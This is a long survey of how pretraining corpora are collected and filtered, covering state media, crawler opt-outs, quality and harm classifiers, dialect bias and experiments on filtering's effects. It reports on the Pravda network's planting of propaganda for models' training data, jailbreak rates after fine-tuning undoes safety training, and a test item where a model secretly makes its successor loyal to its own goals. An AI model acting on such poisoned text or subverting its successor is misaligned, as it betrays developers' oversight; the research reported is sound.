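Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified state media by website instead of by wording. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two more corpora from Common Crawl, for pages from known state outlets. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

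| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

(Some outlets have no label, so the rest are not all independent.)

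In a language with little text online, a few newsrooms can supply much of a model's training text. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The corpora and source lists differ, but a count by website would miss most of the copied text anyway, because so little of it is on government or news sites.

State media make up very little of the English corpus, 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. The part of that share from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%, mainly because independent ones nearly disappeared. These shares imply that independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers opting out of web crawlers.

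They applied outlets' 2025 labels to every year. This affects the trend because the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, moved from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreign readers. To compare controlled outlets, the researchers used 215,984 English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. In their examples, one Russian statement says Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says Russia "annexed" it. Other English-language sources are much larger than both, but within this material a model would have many more chances to learn to predict the Russian wording.

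### Which publishers keep crawlers out

Publishers can change what a corpus represents by withdrawing their documents from it. If publishers withdrew half of the 300 documents that named Canberra as Australia's capital, the best-fitting probability for Sydney would rise from 0.70 to 0.82, even though nobody had written anything new or changed their mind.

The usual way to opt out is a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable and on sites it considers sources of misinformation. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reliable sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler completely, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. About 48% of the reliable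 sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, which matters most for the corpora above, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites.

The difference in actual access may be smaller for some crawlers. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused to serve the page.

Other counts suggest that most large news publishers block AI training crawlers. Search Engine Journal reports that BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found 79% of 100 top American and British news sites blocking at least one. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* gives figures of 81% for the American sites and 77% for the British ones. Restrictions are less common across the web as a whole. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites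 had rules for OpenAI's GPTBot in July 2025.

A 2026 count by the software vendor Thunderbit puts blocking at 88% for German news sites, 80% for French ones and 0% for Russian ones. The figures are the vendor's own and need some caution, but the contrast is large, and Thunderbit attributes it mainly to law. European Union law requires publishers' opt-outs to be machine-readable, and *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, tracks how publishers comply.

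A newspaper that depends on subscriptions loses money by giving its articles away, but a government that pays for articles to persuade people wants them to circulate. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall. Making text easy to collect is therefore a form of influence, even if no official has thought about language models.

The crawler counts don't measure what companies train on. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and archives still hold pages from before the restrictions. Some publishers also make deals with AI companies. Axel Springer, for example, agreed to let OpenAI use its news to answer users' questions, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. Open corpora may therefore lose more independent journalism than the largest companies do.

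### Removing state text, and text aimed at models

The developers of TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, filtered out Russian state material (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). They first removed blacklisted websites, including outlets under EU sanctions, which they regard as a legal obligation and not an editorial choice. They still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This took out about 5% of the Russian documents.

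The developers took the second step because most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, where censorship leaves only one viewpoint on such subjects. Filtering by topic gives the state's account less weight, but it also removes writing by some of the people the state tries to silence. An exiled Russian journalist's articles about the war, or a gay man's forum posts about his life in Kazan, are likely to fall into the same clusters as the propaganda. Ordinary filters also have biases, but these developers made a political judgment openly and gave their reasons. Their benchmarks cover language, knowledge and translation, so they don't show how the removal affected the model's political answers.

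Bergmanis and colleagues also cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that its main aim was apparently to get into models' training data, since it seemed to make little effort to reach human readers. An audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. These claims may not have come from training, because a chatbot with web search can also find them when answering.

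Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they describe has so far been indirect and unintentional. China's newspaper scripts were meant for Chinese readers, whereas text planted for models is written to influence their output. Planted text looks like found text, and crawlers collect it in the same way. Its purpose is closer to that of a demonstration, although the developer neither commissioned nor approved it.

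### Web text written by models

A growing share of web pages has no clear human author. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of Common Crawl pages that contain text a language model wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, ran automated detectors on them, and corrected for the detectors' error rates. The share was about 24% by August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

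The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. It was also lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, and higher in English than in other languages. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the growth to the two least-linked groups of sites, which is only somewhat more than those groups' 70% share of the pages. The estimate covers pages in the crawl, and developers discard many of those before training. It also counts a page whether a model wrote all of it or revised a few paragraphs.

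That last point makes authorship hard to assign. A shop owner may have written her own product descriptions and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar, so the claims are still hers. Another may have published a chatbot's article without reading it, so no person asserted any of its sentences. If a blogger posts a chatbot's Chinese-language answer about the Communist Party, a later corpus may contain the party's view on a page with no visible connection to the party or its newspapers.

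How a chatbot words an answer also depends on its post-training, including the preferences of annotators its developer hired. Once the answer is on a web page, a crawler can collect it, and another company's base model can learn those annotators' preferences in pretraining.

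## How filters decide whose text counts

Curators discard most of the text that crawlers collect before any model trains on it, mainly by using automatic filters. Few of these filters check who wrote a page or whether it is true, but each can change the mix of text a model learns from.

### From crawl to corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one pipeline in unusual detail. The company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English corpus, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, then selected a smaller corpus from it, FineWeb-Edu.

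| Step | What the curators did | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Extracted the main text of each page, without menus | Not given |
| Address, language and repetition filters | Dropped sites on a list of adult addresses, pages that a language detector scored below 0.65 for English, and very repetitive text | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | Kept one page from each group of near-copies in a snapshot | 20 trillion |
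| Heuristic rules | Dropped pages with too many short, repeated or unpunctuated lines | 15 trillion |
| Quality classifier (FineWeb-Edu only) | Kept pages that a classifier rated as educational | 1.3 trillion |

Deduplication affects how often each page counts. The curators first removed near-copies across all the snapshots, working back from the newest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots. In one from 2013, the 10% that survived was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords, so they switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. A page that stays online unchanged can now count once for every snapshot that includes it, which gives extra weight to websites that last.

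The curators looked for heuristic rules by computing more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. They drew 16 candidate rules from the differences and kept the three that most improved small models' scores on standard tests. One of these drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, which removes menus, lists, and presumably much poetry.

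FineWeb's only harm filter is the list of adult web addresses, but other curators do more. C4, an older corpus from Google, leaves out any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words". The curators of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, added a classifier for toxic text.

Developers then choose mixing weights, which determine how much of the training text comes from each corpus. For the small model in *SmolLM2* (2025), they tried several ratios and, again using test scores, settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, another filtered corpus. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on school subjects, and DCLM on everyday reasoning.

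### Filtering the 700 and the 300

Suppose a filter keeps 40% of the 700 documents that name Sydney as Australia's capital and 80% of the 300 that name Canberra. It leaves 280 and 240, so the best-fitting probability for Sydney falls from 0.70 to 280/520, or about 0.54. In general, a filter changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × (share of Sydney documents kept / share of Canberra documents kept)

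Here the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:6. Sydney is still ahead, and would fall behind only if the ratio of the two shares dropped below 3/7.

A filter can do this without checking any facts. In the earlier version of the example, 540 of the 600 forum posts and 160 of the 400 reference pages had Sydney. A filter that keeps 24% of the forum posts and 94% of the reference pages, regardless of their content about Australia, also leaves 280 documents with Sydney and 240 without. It removes most of the forum posts, but nine in ten of those that remain still have Sydney.

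Mixing weights work the same way. If developers train on the remaining reference pages twice for every pass through the forum posts, Sydney's probability falls to 0.48, below Canberra's, even though they haven't added or removed any documents.

### Quality as resemblance to chosen examples

A quality classifier learns to tell two collections of text apart. Curators fill one with texts they consider good and usually fill the other with random web pages. The classifier then scores each new page by estimating the probability that it belongs with the good texts, so the score measures how closely the page resembles the chosen examples. Curators keep mainly the pages with high scores.

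OpenAI's examples of good text for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's voters thus unintentionally helped define good writing for a language model.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using open substitutes for the original texts. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, whose locations they could match to census data. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

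The individual effects were small. Doubling the median home value in a school's area was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in the school's average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between the 968 schools in the main analysis. The schools all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample.

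Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap may come from what students at different schools write about.

The filter did not separate true reporting from false. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 articles from news sources that fact-checkers rated high or low for accuracy, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. A well-written article that put Australia's parliament in Sydney would probably have passed. Poetry and plays by Pulitzer Prize winners also tended to score lower than fan fiction.

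In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of authors than those of high school newspapers. They collected 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators, and used these pages to identify the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They then tested ten filters from earlier language models, six for quality and four for identifying English, on another page from each site.

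A version of the GPT-3 filter, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When set to keep only the top tenth, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A filter that used only Reddit-linked pages as its good examples kept 43% of game developers' pages, which roughly fits the subjects that Reddit users like to link to.

These results give only mixed support to the idea that filters favour the powerful. Pages by individuals generally did better than pages by organisations, perhaps because many organisations' pages are short and list products. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored higher, but the relationship was weak, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores. Topic often mattered more than location, especially for the quality classifiers.

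Location mattered most when filters checked whether a page was in English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages were bilingual. In others, the detectors mistook the names of products, people or places for another language. Asian sites had the lowest English scores even after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. They had already left out pages that one of the detectors scored below 0.5, so their figures may understate the problem. They also tested each filter alone, so the results don't show what a whole pipeline removes.

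### Classifiers trained on models' ratings and answers

To define quality for FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the scores, because running Llama on the whole corpus would have cost too much.

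The researchers tested the classifier on the other 50,000 pages, and it scored 82% on F1, a common measure of accuracy. They treated Llama's scores as the truth, so the result measures agreement with Llama rather than with teachers. Compared with FineWeb, the selected corpus contained more text about education, history and politics, and less about business, entertainment and travel.

The cut-off score also affects how much text is kept. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that this leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a cut-off of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning tests and performance on other tests.

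Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) went further in letting test results define quality. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), they started from 240 trillion tokens of web text and compared filters by training models on what each one selected. The best filter was a simple classifier trained on carefully chosen examples. People's judgments of quality had "only limited value" for finding text that improved the models. The people who write the questions in a popular test therefore have some influence over which web pages count as good, even though they never see those pages.

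DCLM's classifier is named fasttext-oh-eli5, after its positive examples. "OH" stands for OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers, most of them written by language models. "ELI5" stands for Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier as distinguishing "instruction-like text" from web data.

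Such filters can bring annotators' judgments back into found text. OpenHermes consists of curated demonstrations, so DCLM's curators were selecting web pages partly for their resemblance to post-training data. The influence is less direct in FineWeb-Edu. Annotators' preferences helped shape how Llama 3 answers questions, including a question about how educational a page is, and its answers then determined which pages other developers' base models learn from. The annotators never saw those pages. No one seems to have measured how much the annotators' preferences, Llama's own pretraining and the prompt each affected the scores. The prompt's influence is the easiest to identify because Penedo and colleagues wrote it to emphasize school knowledge.

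A classifier can also learn features that nobody meant to reward. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that a classifier whose good examples came from OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, scored pages partly by length. Dropping the long documents from OpenOrca didn't fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages in the comparison.

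These classifiers are still in use. *DAiSy*, a November 2026 paper on selecting training data, uses FineWeb-Edu as its example of high-quality text. Sabolčec and colleagues extended both classifiers to more than 100 languages. They used a language model to translate about 5 million documents into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict the scores from the original text. The new classifier could also distinguish encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages in languages missing from its training data.

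A classifier can now help decide which Basque pages a model learns from, using an idea of educational value from an English prompt. Models trained on the text this classifier selected did about as well on tests of regional and cultural knowledge as models trained on text from a classifier built with multilingual examples. That result is somewhat reassuring about the models' knowledge, but it doesn't show whose pages the first classifier rejected.

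### What audits find about dialect

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched open corpora for African American Vernacular English, which they call African American Language. It made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. They ran 16 filters on web pages in this dialect and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Vernacular English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so filters that use formal text as a model don't always penalise dialect.

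These figures depend on an automatic dialect classifier, built from tweets, that makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked samples of the texts it had picked out in C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts it had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. Some of the drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from removing spam. The test of the 16 filters has the same weakness, because it used pages with a probability of at least 0.8. The filters probably remove more of this dialect, but it's hard to say how much more.

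Even where the dialect appears in C4, its speakers may not have written it. The native speakers thought 51% of the texts with identifiable features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't look human-written, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.

### Harm filters

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues audited C4's list of bad words and found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English. They also found that such lists remove non-pornographic text from queer people and sex educators.

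Deas and colleagues later counted about 395 million documents in C4 without the blocklist and about 365 million with it, a loss of roughly 8%. The number of documents that the dialect classifier labelled as African American fell from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%. The labels are as unreliable here as elsewhere, but the difference is large. The blocklist also removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, which was some of what its makers wanted.

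In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have become less open about harm filters. In its report on the Gemma models, for example, Google says little more than that it used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text. Auditors therefore have to work with open or rebuilt filters, which may differ from those the largest companies use.

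They then tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, counting how many mentions of people with Wikidata entries each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from former colonies and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
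| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as good examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as good examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the quality filters did the opposite. The quality filters changed the balance more because they removed much more text. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, and the figures imply that this share fell to about 21.2% with the blocklist and rose to about 24.7% with the quality classifier based on Reddit links. The harm filters also changed which women remained. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which wasn't among the most common in the unfiltered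 text.

A quality filter is a poor substitute for a harm filter. The one based on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined four harm filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One of the filters, C4's blocklist, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The other three filters flagged transgender mentions no more often than cisgender ones.

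The researchers calculated these percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not from all such sentences on the web. Suppose there were 1,000 sentences about each group, and at least one filter flagged 100 about transgender people and 200 about cisgender people. At the reported rates, the blocklist would have flagged 77 and 97 of these, so it would have removed fewer sentences about transgender people. The audit shows that the blocklist caught a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people, but not whether it removes sentences about them more often.

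Counting mentions also doesn't show who wrote the text. A sentence about a transgender woman may come from her own blog, a pornographic site or an abusive page, and removing it has a different effect in each case. The studies of school newspapers and personal websites provide more information about authors.

The regional results are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central Americans and 46.4% of those that mention Western Europeans. The paper doesn't report how many sentences each region had, only that there were 9,975 across all seventeen regions and that a region needed at least 50 to be included. The percentages imply higher minimums for some regions. Another filter flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, so there must have been at least 400 of them. The Eastern European percentages could come from as few as 63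 sentences.

Several hundred sentences may still be weak evidence if they come from a handful of sites or are copies of one advertisement, because a filter will tend to treat them alike. A rate as high as 99.3% makes this a real possibility, and the confidence intervals for these rates were calculated as if every sentence were independent.

For the audit, Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students on an internship to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the filters are wrong in practice. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both usually voted to keep.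 Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

Some of the filters' mistakes were clear. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about examining warts, and one student pointed out that removing it would mean losing health information for people who have them. Other cases had no obvious answer. The students cited the sexual objectification of sex workers as a reason to remove text, but they wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

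## What filtering changes in the trained model

If a filter removes a larger share of the documents that call Sydney the capital than of those that name Canberra, the probability of Sydney that best fits the remaining text falls. But a real model also generalises from other text, and post-training changes the model again, so researchers study the effects of filtering by training models on different versions of a corpus and comparing them.

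### Early experiments with toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that annotators had rated for insults, threats and obscenity. Here and in most of the later studies, "toxic" text means text that such a classifier scores highly.

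Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxic text, even after further training on that task. The models that recognised it best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents. The strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39% of C4, lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. Some of that drop may come from having less text, although a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised the same average by 0.7%.

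Quality filtering made the models' output more toxic. This fits the later finding that a quality filter based on Wikipedia keeps most of the sentences that harm filters flag. But removing the highest-quality text also made the output more toxic, so the number of toxic documents alone probably can't explain both results.

Developers can also keep bad text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text later, they started with the "good" marker.

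Suppose a scorer marks 630 of the 700 Sydney documents as bad, and 30 of the 300 Canberra documents. Deleting everything marked bad leaves 70 Sydney documents and 270 Canberra documents, and the best-fitting probability for Sydney drops from 0.70 to 0.21. If the documents are labeled instead of deleted, the probability of Sydney is also 0.21 after the "good" marker, but 0.95 after the "bad" marker. The model still learns the error, but also learns to associate it with the "bad" marker.

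In the experiment, labelling reduced the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tested labelling on personal information, such as email addresses, and on badly formatted code. Deletion came first or second on all three tasks, but it reduced the models' general capability more than any other method on personal information and code.

The results also depended on when the labelling began. The score for personal information was 0.0013 when the researchers labelled all the training text, 0.0018 when they labelled only the last half, and 0.0023 when they labelled only the last tenth. The models were very small, and the program that labelled the training text also scored the output, so its errors would not show up in the results. Prompts designed to provoke bad output still worked, and kept getting more effective over ten rounds of attempts.

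### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text in pretraining might help developers remove toxic behaviour later. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making it less toxic.

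One of these, called steering, uses directions in a model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text. While the model generates text, the researchers push its activity towards the harmless side. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of text about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
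| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained without them. The difference was small for demonstrations. Strong steering also harmed ordinary text prediction more in the 4chan model than in the other, so the 2.6 is less impressive than it looks. Weak steering is a fairer example because it did very little damage to either model.

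Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, which gives later training a clearer target. Their evidence is that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan. The benefit of steering shrank once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the text. With strong steering, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers worked 38.5% of the time on the model with 10% 4chan and 46% of the time on the one without. These results don't measure the models' opinions, and a model that has learned to be polite may still have picked up some of 4chan's.

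Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, got a similar result by the opposite method, removing harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages. After safety post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to undo safety training, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

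| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages, plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags on harmful passages | About 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained none of the patterns the model later had to refuse. A five-point gap between two models is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the 4chan experiment.

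The tags work much like Korbak and colleagues' labels. When the researchers added tags only during post-training, about 30% of the harmful requests succeeded, so the timing mattered here too.

Rewriting a page can add a moral judgment as well as remove one. In one example, the original page is a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that some people did not believe everyone was equal. The dialogue condemns the lynching, whereas the caption described the photograph. A small Llama model wrote the dialogue from the researchers' prompt, so its moral view comes from the researchers and Llama, not from anyone on the original website.

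### Changing what a model reads about AI

The studies so far measured offensive or harmful output. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an attitude. They asked whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered version, they removed documents about AI and about hostile machines in fiction, about 9% of the main corpus. For other versions, they had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision, and added enough of these to make up about 1% of the training text. In the positive documents the AI acts as its developers would want, and in the negative ones it doesn't.

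The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers based the added documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training |
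|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus positive documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus positive documents | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Unfiltered, plus negative documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |

(The last column uses the questions behind the added documents, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

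Filtering alone helped, but adding positive documents helped far more. With those documents in the corpus, filtering made only a few points' difference to the base model and less after post-training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model with positive documents (15.6%) did slightly worse than the unfiltered model with them (13.2%).

The positive documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, giving 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were spread through the whole corpus. Average scores on standard capability tests fell slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

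In the last row of the table, negative documents made the base model worse on one set of questions, but after post-training that model unexpectedly did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan. But the improvement didn't appear when they added the negative documents late. Those models chose the bad action about 42% of the time after the same post-training, so adding bad examples isn't a reliable way to make a model better.

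Most of the text that the filter removed was not meant as advice to a machine. A novelist who invents a murderous computer isn't recommending murder, and a safety researcher who describes deception is trying to prevent it. The effect on the base model suggests that a model can learn a behavior from writers who depicted it without endorsing it.

The two-choice questions are very different from real decisions, and the researchers trained each version only once. The positive documents also closely resembled the test. When the researchers used fiction instead, including *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, it worked much less well. The effect extended to new scenarios in the held-back questions, but those were still about AI safety.

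### Removing knowledge

Deletion has worked best against technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to list technical terms from relevant papers. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main corpus. A second version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the term list would have excluded from the last stage of training.

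The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else the researchers tested. They were also slow to relearn the subject when O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. They resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards from post-training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt contained it.

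Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, worked with single tokens instead of whole documents. Their target was medicine, as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, and their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In one version they changed only the loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(token t | all preceding tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 if a classifier labels the token as medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the medical words as context but never learns to predict them. In a stricter version, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model could not read it either.

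With the stricter method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 as much. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores in biology fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change.

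The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is some reason to expect the method to work on larger models. How long the effect of filtering lasts may depend on the subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a newer paper from October 2026, tests this on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A model with 3 billion parameters, pretrained without viral proteins, scored 0.116 lower than an unfiltered one on viral tests, measured as a rank correlation. Further training on a mixture that included viral proteins nearly halved the gap, to 0.063, and the gap was no longer statistically significant by one of the paper's tests.

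### Why an attitude is harder to remove

A classifier can find most medical text by its vocabulary. But people can express contempt for a group in ordinary words, so a filter can catch slurs and will still keep a polite article that treats immigrants as a burden. It will also keep a thousand accurate sentences about male professors, because no single document among them contains anything to remove.

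Attitudes are also much easier than facts for a model to rebuild after filtering. A model that has never read about bone cysts cannot work out what they are from pages about cooking, but a model that knows ordinary words for people, disgust and blame can combine them into an insult it has never seen. A single sentence in a prompt can also supply an attitude, and the filtered biology models show that a model can use information given in a prompt.

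A model may be unable to answer a question if filtering removed the relevant knowledge, but it still has to produce some response if filtering removed only an attitude. If a developer deletes every document that opposes free childcare, the model will learn from the documents that remain, including those in favour, so it won't become neutral about childcare.

Rathi and Radford's own results give some support to this distinction. When they trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, the one with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. Their explanation is that it only had to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because it will have seen the same words in harmless sentences. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease,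 so developers could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

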